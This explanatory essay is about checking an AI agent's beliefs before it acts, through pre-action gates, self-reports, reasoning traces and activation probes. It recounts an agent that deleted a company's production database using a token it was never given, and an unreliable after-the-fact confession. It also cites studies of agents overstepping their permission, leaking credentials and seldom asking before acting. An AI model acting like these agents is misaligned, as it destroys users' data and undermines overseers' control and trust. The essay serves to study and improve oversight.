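# Checking what an AI agent believes before it acts

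## What is a belief check before an action, and what could it catch?

A belief check is a safety measure for AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Before a risky action runs, the check estimates what the agent believes about its situation and holds the action back if that belief looks false or uncertain. It is meant to prevent accidents in which an agent acts reasonably on a false belief about its situation.

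An accident that looks like this became public in April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a coding agent working in its staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depend on, and its backups. All of it was deleted in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24. Railway had recovered the data by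 April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It added, "I didn't check if the volume ID was shared across environments".

That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the details come from Crane, who was writing about thirty hours after the deletion and was angry with both vendors. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the core of the story: the request carried a valid token, Railway's system ran it at once, and nobody had told the agent to delete a database. (The two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens.) But the only evidence of what the agent believed is its own explanation, written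 after the deletion in reply to an upset user. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argued that nobody should expect a chatbot in that position to apportion fault accurately. The explanation is also suspect because it opens by repeating, in capitals, what Gizmodo takes to be one of the agent's instructions, a rule against guessing. A model with that rule in its context, asked why things went wrong, could easily produce the word "guessed" whatever had happened before the call.

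The agent may have been certain that the volume belonged to staging. It may have had doubts, or seen some sign of the truth, and gone ahead anyway. Or it may never have considered where the volume belonged. The deletion request would be the same in every case, and we can't tell from the confession which one happened. We might be able to tell from a reading of the agent's belief taken before the call.

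### Where the check sits

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing its instructions and the conversation so far. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a shell command or a web search. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

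The model only writes text. Other software carries out the actions it requests, such as deleting a file, so a check can run after the request and before the action. This check is a gate that can let the call through, block it or send it for review. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes one that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can set up. It is a script called a "PreToolUse" hook, which runs after the model has filled in the tool's parameters and before the call goes ahead. The script receives the tool's name and input, and it can allow the call, deny it, ask the user or defer it. After a denial, the model receives the reason and continues working, so a mistaken block usually delays the task rather than ending it.

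The gate should look at what a command will affect, because the command's wording often doesn't show the danger. The example script in Anthropic's documentation denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, a common way to delete a directory by force. It would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, because that was a web request containing `volumeDelete`. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files, data or databases. A pattern search missed 77% of them.

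Waiting to see the result of an action is worse than checking beforehand. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a user can ignore a bad chat reply, while a bad action has already changed the environment. Signs of an error can also appear late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and identified the error that determined each failure. Half the runs had made that error by step 7 and could no longer be saved by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

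### The four steps

A belief check inside such a gate goes like this:

1. List the action's premises, the statements about the world that must be true for the action to do what the agent intends. For the PocketOS deletion they include: this volume belongs to staging, no other environment uses it, and deleting it will cure the credential problem.
2. Read how strongly the agent believes each premise.
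3. Compare that belief with evidence about the actual state of affairs or, where the gate has no evidence, with a doubt threshold, the minimum confidence that an action of this kind requires.
4. Allow the call, block it, or ask. The question can go to the user, or back to the agent with an instruction to look more closely.

The unusual part of the check is reading the agent's belief, which the gate can do in three ways. It can ask the agent and accept its answer. It can search the reasoning trace, the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts (often called the chain of thought). Or it can use the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). People can't interpret activations directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns from activations recorded on labeled examples to predict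 a property such as whether a statement is true. An estimate obtained in any of these ways is a belief read-out. The first two methods need only text, but the third needs activations, which are available only to whoever runs the model and not to ordinary customers of a closed model.

The doubt threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose the action gains *g* if the premise is true and loses *L* if it is false, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the agent's probability for the premise is *p*, the action is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *g*). If a correct deletion saves an hour and a wrong one loses a thousand, the threshold is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%, so an agent that is 95% sure should stop and check. When an action depends on five independent premises, each 98% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only about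 90%. These calculations assume a calibrated read-out, one where about 95% of the premises that score 0.95 are true.

Some gates don't read the agent's beliefs. *StateMirror* (2026) extracts the conditions that a coding agent's action depends on, such as whether a file exists or a software package contains a certain component, and tests them directly on the machine. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) has access to the text of the action and the local environment, but not to the model's intent. When a gate can look up a fact, the agent's belief about it seems to add little. Belief read-outs would therefore have to prove useful on premises that the gate can't look up, or can't look up in time.

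### Four ways to act on a false premise

Agents often fail because they act on false premises. Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors in their failed runs by cause. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two human annotators settled them. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, followed by lack of knowledge at 24.0%. The agents' models date from 2025, so the shares may have changed since. Most of these errors left a task unfinished rather than destroying a database.

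"Unverified assumption" still covers several different internal states, and the usefulness of a read-out depends on which one the agent is in. The table uses the false PocketOS premise "only staging uses this volume" as its example.

| Case | How the agent stands to the premise | What an accurate read-out gives |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Takes it as true, with little doubt | High belief, just as for a true premise |
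| Hidden doubt | Is unsure, and acts as if sure | Middling belief |
| Overridden evidence | Holds information that contradicts it, and acts anyway | Low belief, or signs of conflict |
| Unconsidered premise | Has never raised the question | Perhaps nothing |

A confident error is the simplest of these, and the one where reading beliefs helps least. In one run from Zhao and colleagues' collection, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro had to set up a shared directory. The system reported that it couldn't find `sudo`, the program that runs commands with administrator rights. The agent wrote that it *seemed* to lack those rights. One step later it stated this as fact, and it ended up building the directory in the wrong place. An accurate read-out at that point would show that the agent believed it lacked permission, but it would show the same for an agent that really did lack permission. Only outside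 evidence can distinguish the two, so a gate that triggers only above a certain level of doubt lets this error through. Long runs probably make the problem worse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that commit early to an assumption, reuse it over many steps and then treat intermediate outputs as confirmation.

Read-outs look most promising for catching hidden doubt. If the PocketOS agent was guessing, its internal state may have encoded a probability well below certainty, even though its request looked decisive. A gate could have stopped the call using only that doubt and the fact that the action was irreversible, without any information about how Railway organises its volumes.

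In cases of overridden evidence, the agent already has the information it needs to get the answer right. Zhao and colleagues attributed 4.1% of decisive errors to agents that carried on despite evidence against their assumption. They also found that only 37% of failed runs responded to even one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 92% of successful runs. A read-out could show whether the agent had taken in the evidence. In the `sudo` run, the agent's second command told the system to create the directory and, only if that worked, to run `sudo`. The error about `sudo` therefore meant that the directory had been created. The agent had that error in its context, but went on to say it couldn't create the directory. If the model had drawn the right inference somewhere in its activations and acted against it, a probe might find low belief in the premise that it couldn't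 create the directory. If it never drew the inference, the probe would find high belief in that false premise. Low belief followed by action would also raise the question of whether the belief the gate read was the one that determined the agent's action.

A belief check could also catch a premise that the agent never mentions. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, which had taken weeks of computation, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved. Of the 65 unsafe actions in their audit, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. (Language models made these judgements, and the two judges disagreed more about safety than about anything else.) This silence could equally mean that the agent never thought about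 the risk or that it was confident the action was safe. A GPT-5 run in Zhao and colleagues' study is ambiguous in the same way. A command to enter a project folder failed without printing anything, the agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and nothing revealed the mistake until step 23. The steps reproduced in the study don't show the agent considering whether the command had worked.

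An agent asked "Is this the only copy?" will answer even if it had no belief about this beforehand, and the question may create the belief that the answer expresses. The question could still be useful in a gate, because it may prompt the agent to check, but the answer is then worthless as a measurement of what lay behind the action. Probes have a similar problem, since they return a number for any activations, including those of a model that had computed nothing about the matter. The check therefore depends mostly on listing the action's premises. The gate can test "no other copy exists" only if it is on the list, because no read-out will supply a missing premise.

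### True beliefs without permission

The PocketOS agent seems to have both acted on a false belief and lacked permission, which are separate faults. If the volume had belonged only to staging, as the agent believed, no car rental firm would have lost a booking. But the agent would still have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a token that Crane had created for managing web domains.

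Researchers have begun to measure action without permission as a separate problem, which they call overeager behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a problem of authorisation, because users rarely say which actions are off-limits and the agent has to infer the limits from context. *SNARE* (2026), which generates test scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The rate in ordinary work may well be lower. In one scenario, a routine data migration, all four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials. A check on the agent's premises would not catch such a leak if the agent is right that the credentials are real, where the database is and that the migration will run.

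One could add "the user permits this" to the list of beliefs to check, but it isn't clear there would be much to read. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 500-scenario benchmark in which removing only the explicit statement of the agent's authority from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent was following a sentence about scope rather than working out the task's limits for itself. If so, an agent without that sentence may have no settled belief about permission for the check to detect. Narrower access tokens would address part of the problem without a belief check.

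### Measuring a check's mistakes

A gate's false-negative rate is the share of bad actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of good actions that it blocks. Zhao and colleagues measured similar rates by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening stretch of a run and judge whether the run could no longer succeed. Where a false premise had caused the failure, the monitor caught 15% of cases when it knew only the task's name and 32% when it also had the task's requirements, which are false-negative rates of 85% and 68%. On early stretches of successful runs, its false-positive rate was 2–3%. The monitor judged whole runs rather than single calls, so a real gate's rates could be quite different, but false premises are evidently hard to spot from the outside, even for a capable model that can read the transcript.

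Most detectors produce a score, and the gate blocks any action that scores above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more bad actions but also blocks more good ones. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad action above a random good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

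AUROC is convenient, but it can mislead anyone building a gate, because two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in how many bad actions they stop without false alarms. Suppose one detector scores 90% of bad actions above every good action and the remaining 10% below every good action. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can stop nine in ten bad actions with no false alarms. A second detector scores a tenth of the good actions above every bad action and the rest below. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it can't stop any bad actions without also blocking a tenth of the good ones.

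## Can a gate learn what the agent believes by asking it?

Asking an agent is the easiest way to learn what it believes, and a question can cover any premise that someone can put into words. But a gate's designer has to know how closely the agent's answer reflects whatever is driving its action.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question in a separate call. When the agent proposes an action, the gate takes a premise from its list and sends the model the transcript so far, followed by a question such as "Does only staging use this volume?" If the answer is no, the gate holds the action back. Some providers also expose the probability the model gave to the word "yes", which the gate can use as a score. The gate should question the same model that runs the agent, because a different model would answer from its own beliefs rather than the agent's.

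The gate can instead prompt the agent for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that only staging uses this volume. If the probability is calibrated, the gate can compare it directly with *L*/(*L* + *g*).

A third method makes the agent list the action's preconditions and name a source for each, such as a tool output or a sentence from the user. The PocketOS agent would have needed a source for "this volume belongs to staging", and by its own account it had checked nothing. A gate can detect a missing source without measuring the agent's confidence. It also has to check that the source is about the same thing the action would affect. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent wants to refund a charge, and a matching amount on a different charge doesn't support the refund. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes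 a gate that postpones an action while its evidence is incomplete and tells the agent what is missing. It does this up to three times for the same target.

An agent that writes its own list of premises can leave out one it never thought about. The system in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) avoids this by attaching the list to the tool. Sending an email always requires a trusted recipient, a text that the user intended and a permitted attachment, whatever the agent declares. Separate verifiers check each condition, and the gate then allows the action, asks about it or blocks it. However, someone has to write the lists in advance, and this system has them for only five kinds of action.

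The fourth method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The gate first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "staging only" and "just the staging environment" count as one. It then computes the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, credit this measure, semantic entropy, to work by Kuhn and colleagues from 2023.

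Suppose the gate asks ten times which environments use the volume. Seven answers name only staging, two name staging and production, and one says there is no way to tell. With natural logarithms, which give H in nats, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so H is about 0.80. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give log 10, or about 2.30.

Entropy measures how much the answers vary, not how likely they are to be wrong. All ten samples come from the same model reading the same text, and they differ only in the random choice of words. If a misleading file name convinces the model that the volume belongs to staging, it will probably do so in all ten. The entropy is then 0, as it would be for a true belief. Asking different models may not help much either. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether a coding agent would succeed at a task,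 all three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### How well stated confidence matches results

The same study measured how accurate stated probabilities are. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, but only 35%, 22% and 27% of the patches were correct.

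A gate can correct overconfidence by scaling the agent's estimates down. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and reduced its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, which separated successes from failures poorly, with AUROCs of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. A well-calibrated score that separates them this weakly has to stay close to the average success rate nearly all the time, so it is of little use to a gate.

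Agents are overconfident outside programming too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 agents overestimated their success on all five benchmarks tested, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

Tools can raise or lower a model's confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, studied questions that the small model Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in the wrong answers rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training with a search tool. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after training with a code interpreter. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. An agent that picks up a false premise while searching through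 files is probably closer to the search case.

Training can improve the ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed, and rewarded them when the number matched the outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79–0.86, because long runs tend to fail. With the influence of both factors removed, the trained confidence still scored 0.63–0.81.

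In live runs, Hathidara's trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which is closer to what a gate needs.

All these studies had models predict whether a task would succeed, while a gate needs them to judge whether one premise is true. Models may be better at this narrower question, but these results give no reason to assume so.

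### How the wording changes the answer

A model's stated confidence depends on the format it must use. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If all three measured the same underlying confidence, they should correlate strongly, but the correlation was only 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

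Part of the reason is that the model stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, which leaves little variation to correlate. But its choices also contradicted its numbers. Under that scoring, answering scores higher on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. The tested model passed in 26.8% of the cases where it stated 90 or more.

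A gate's designer can worry less about small changes in a question's wording than about the form of the answer. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two slightly different ways, and the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable under rewording, though less so in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

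Offering "uncertain" as an answer can also make models miss real changes in belief. In *MuSeToM* (2026), models read short stories and judged whether an event had changed a character's belief. When "uncertain" was available, they wrongly reported a change in 35.0% of the hardest cases, down from 41.7%, but they also recognised only 59.2% of real changes, down from 76.7%. The test concerned a character's beliefs rather than the model's own, but a gate that offers "uncertain" could have the same trade-off.

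Reviewers can also be told to look for faults, and Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so a gate could get the same benefit by raising its cut-off. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on the bad patches, which is the desired effect, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

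Putting a premise into words can also change what the agent does. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as deleting a folder that, according to its record, contained one item. Without any comment from the user, 27 agents went ahead in 67% of runs on average. When the user falsely added that the folder was empty, they went ahead in 28%. The agents seem to have checked the statement against the record. But when a search result showed one flight reservation and gave the total as two, the false statement "there is only one" raised the rate of cancellation and similar actions from 65% to 78%, averaged over 18 agents. So a gate that asks about a premise may prevent some accidents by prompting a check, but it may also reinforce the mistake.

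### What a separate call can reach

A language model works everything out from the text it receives in each call and doesn't carry beliefs over from earlier calls. If the gate adds its question to the exact text that produced the action, the model can at least draw on the same processing of that text. Often the gate won't have that text. The harness may have shortened the transcript, or the provider may withhold the reasoning trace. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, returned no reasoning text in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the agent guessed that the volume belonged to staging in a passage the gate can't see, the model won't have that guess when it answers the gate's question.

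Even with identical text, asking the agent what it believes may create the belief it reports. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that prompts sometimes seem to change what a model believes, so it can contradict itself across two contexts and be honest in both.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models have good access to their own states. One of the negative results comes from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which found that a model's answers about language predict its own word probabilities no better than they predict those of a nearly identical model.

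The review *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment. Researchers trained models to make choices that gave random weights to different attributes, then asked them in a separate context how heavily they weighted each one. The models' reports correlated with the real weights at about 0.5. Untrained models' guesses showed almost no correlation, so the trained models couldn't have relied on common sense. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and the models may have been recalling a fact about themselves learned in training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted concepts directly in models' activations and asked the models about them. Some reports were accurate and depended on the planted concept, but the ability was inconsistent, and models sometimes make such reports up.

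An explanation given after the action, like the PocketOS confession, is even weaker evidence, because the model can infer a plausible reason from the action and its result, as an outside reader could. According to the survey, models asked to explain a biased answer usually justified it without mentioning the bias.

Seeing finished work can mislead a model even before the result is known. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. An agent that reviewed the finished patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Across all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the patch, though the differences were too small to be certain.

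### InferAct: inferring the task from the actions

A gate can also leave the agent alone and work out what it thinks it is doing from its behaviour. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, built a detector of this kind called InferAct, which Fang and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. It runs only when the agent attempts an action from a list of risky ones, and it has two steps:

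1. A language model reads the agent's actions and their results, without the user's request, and infers what task the agent seems to be carrying out.
2. The model then compares this with the request. Would completing the inferred task also complete the user's task? If the action comes midway through a job, the model also judges whether the agent is on the right track. If not, InferAct alerts the user.

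In one example, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the mismatch, but the other methods did not.

Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on online shopping (WebShop), question answering with a search tool (HotPotQA) and simulated household jobs (ALFWorld). The agent was GPT-4 Turbo, and the detector was GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-3-70B. They compared InferAct with five baselines: a direct question about whether the run was correct, a majority vote over five such answers, the probability of the answer "false", the entropy of that probability, and a score built up step by step. InferAct scored best overall in eight of the nine combinations of task and detector.

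The paper gives combined scores and total errors, but these are enough to calculate the separate rates. For shopping with Llama-3-70B as the detector, they are:

| Method | Wrong purchases missed (of 182) | False alarms (of 90 correct purchases) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 174 (96%) | 3 (3%) |
| Majority of five answers | 173 (95%) | 4 (4%) |
| Probability of "false" | 41 (23%) | 71 (79%) |
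| InferAct, true-or-false answer | 17 (9%) | 65 (72%) |
| InferAct, probability | 33 (18%) | 53 (59%) |

Asking directly was almost useless here, and asking five times caught one more wrong purchase. InferAct caught most of the wrong purchases but also flagged more than half of the correct ones. Two thirds of the purchases were wrong, so flagging every purchase would have produced 90 errors, four more than the 86 from InferAct's probability version.

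It did better on household jobs with the same detector, missing 4 of 18 failures and raising 7 false alarms in 87 successful runs. In question answering with GPT-4 Turbo, it missed 43 of 68 wrong answers and raised 14 false alarms, compared with 45 missed and 22 false alarms for the direct question. The detectors date from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably do better.

The alerts were still useful when someone could respond to them. Fang and colleagues simulated a user who knew the right product and could inspect at most half of the runs. After three rounds of feedback guided by InferAct, the agent's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. Inspecting every run would have raised it to 57.0%.

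InferAct infers the agent's goal, but a belief check needs more than that. It can detect that an agent is buying the wrong shades because it has both the request and the purchase to compare. If the agent has the right goal but a false belief about which volume belongs to staging, the detector works from the same misleading transcript and may well make the same error.

### Do agents ask when they don't know?

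A gate would have less need to question an agent that raised its own doubts, but an agent's silence is poor evidence that it has none. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for missing information, using 69 kinds of software operations task, each worded in 32 ways that left out varying amounts of what the agent needed to know. The share of runs in which agents asked a clarifying question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% across five combinations of model and harness. The harness made a large difference, with the same small OpenAI model asking in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode.

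The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but higher stakes barely affected them. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or production systems. An agent should be more certain before acting when the possible loss is greater. When the instruction fully named its target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

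In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. When tasks lacked information, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in a fourth. They rarely asked about limits on what they were allowed to do. When those limits were removed from the instructions, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke the limits in every task they completed. They could hardly have followed limits they hadn't been told about, but they could have asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised the share of tasks completed within the limits from zero to only 3.2%.

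Direct questions can bring out doubts that don't appear otherwise. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when simply given the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time. Most of the 36 older agents in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' study could report that a second matching record existed, although many of them acted on the first one.

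The newest models in that study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were much more careful. When a search displayed one record but listed the number of matches as two, they always opened the second record and never acted without asking. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when there was only one match. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, if the search returned the wrong customer first, two of these models changed that customer's account in about one in five conversations.

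Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that no amount of questioning the model can fix this. Suppose one situation has a single matching record and another has two, but everything the agent can read is the same in both. Then the agent is equally likely to act before asking the user in both situations, whatever the model or prompt. If what it can read differs slightly, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of transcripts.

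The proof covers gates that read only the transcript. Such a gate can make the agent more cautious, but the agent will be equally cautious in both situations. The experimental results were consistent with this. An instruction to stop and ask whenever the records were unclear made most agents over 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one record. But when the search hid the second record, no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points between the two situations. To stop only the bad action, the gate needs a fact that the agent hasn't seen, or an answer from the user.

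## Does the agent's written reasoning show what it is acting on?

Many agents write a reasoning trace before they act, so a gate can check the trace for the agent's premises instead of asking about them. This avoids the risk that a question creates the belief expressed in the answer. But a trace shows the agent's beliefs only if it includes the important premises and the agent is acting on what it wrote.

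### Turning a trace into a list of claims

A trace checker first has to separate factual claims from everything else the agent wrote. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) does this by prompting a language model to extract complete, self-contained facts and leave out plans and restatements of the question. A gate needs only some of these facts. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) extracts the claims that materially drive the agent's reasoning and links each one to the action it led to. The checker then looks for a source for each claim and flags any claim without one. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) looks for sources by pairing claims with the tool calls that should support them.

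Here is an invented example. A user asks an agent to free up space on a server that builds software. The agent runs two commands. One reports how full the disk is, and the other lists the directories with their sizes and the dates they last changed. The agent then writes:

> The disk is 97% full. The largest directory is /srv/cache-2, at 410 GB. It contains only build caches, which the build system can recreate. Nothing has changed in it for two weeks, so no running job needs it. I'll delete it.

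| Claim | Source in the tool results | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is 97% full | Disk report | Accept |
| /srv/cache-2 is the largest directory, at 410 GB | Directory listing | Accept |
| It contains only build caches | None | Flag |
| The build system can recreate them | None | Flag |
| Nothing has changed in it for two weeks | Date in the directory listing | Accept |
| No running job needs it | None, but the agent inferred it from the date | Depends on the rules |

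The agent probably inferred both flagged claims from the directory's name. If they are wrong, the deletion could destroy something irreplaceable. The gate should therefore check the directory's contents before allowing the deletion, much as *StateMirror* tests an action's conditions on the machine.

Checkers differ on how to treat inferences like the one in the last row. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) requires exact or nearly word-for-word support for every premise, and labels the whole reasoning step "not grounded" if one premise lacks it. That would flag a lot of sound reasoning, because a useful step usually goes beyond what a tool returned. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) allows reasonable inferences and flags only specific, verifiable facts that the evidence lacks or contradicts, so "no running job needs it" might pass.

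Even the accepted claim about the date goes beyond what its source establishes. On Linux, a directory's date changes when a program adds, removes or renames something directly inside it, but not when a program writes to a file that is already there. A job could have been writing its results to existing files in /srv/cache-2 the whole time.

Simpler checks can run without a language model. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses text matching to test whether every identifier, file path and number in an agent's final answer appeared in some tool output. It would find nothing wrong in this trace, because the path and the numbers are genuine. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of each tool call, so that the model can't forge it, and compares the agent's claims with those records. The system detected 94.2% of invented tool references, 87.6% of wrong counts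 and 91.3% of false claims that something was absent, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. These are all mistakes about what a tool did or returned. If an agent guessed what a directory contains, the signed records would show only that no tool call had checked.

Judging whether a piece of reasoning is sound is much harder than looking up its sources. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three open models analyse code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, then assessed the analyses using the code, the trace and the reference answer. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had found incorrect, the jury marked only 4 as incorrect. One that it unanimously accepted claimed that null characters hidden in a string would make a program write past the end of its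 memory. That couldn't happen, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. When Li and colleagues required quoted code as evidence for every precondition, the jury accepted almost nothing.

### Does the decision come before the reasoning?

A checker could assess every claim correctly and still learn little about why the agent acted. The agent might have decided to delete the directory before writing its reasoning, then written reasons to fit that decision.

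*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response could be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no available tool would help. The second benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixed simple requests that a tool could meet with requests that didn't match any of the tools.

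They recorded each model's activations just before its first reasoning token and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The best probes had AUROCs above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Probes trained on activations from about 5% of the way into the trace did noticeably worse, but accuracy recovered to almost 100% by the end. Predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

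An accurate prediction doesn't prove that the model had already decided. If someone asks for a song and the only available tool changes the volume, anyone can predict that a competent model won't call that tool. The probe may have detected that mismatch rather than a decision.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision by altering the activations, a technique called steering. They averaged the activations before reasoning over the requests where the model called a tool (μ₊) and over those where it didn't (μ₋), and took the difference:

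v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations *h* at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. They tested each direction on 100 new requests where the model had originally done the opposite. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting:

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
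|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(For the 49%, another table in the paper lists 45 flips out of 100.) As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size. It flipped no decisions, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the effect.

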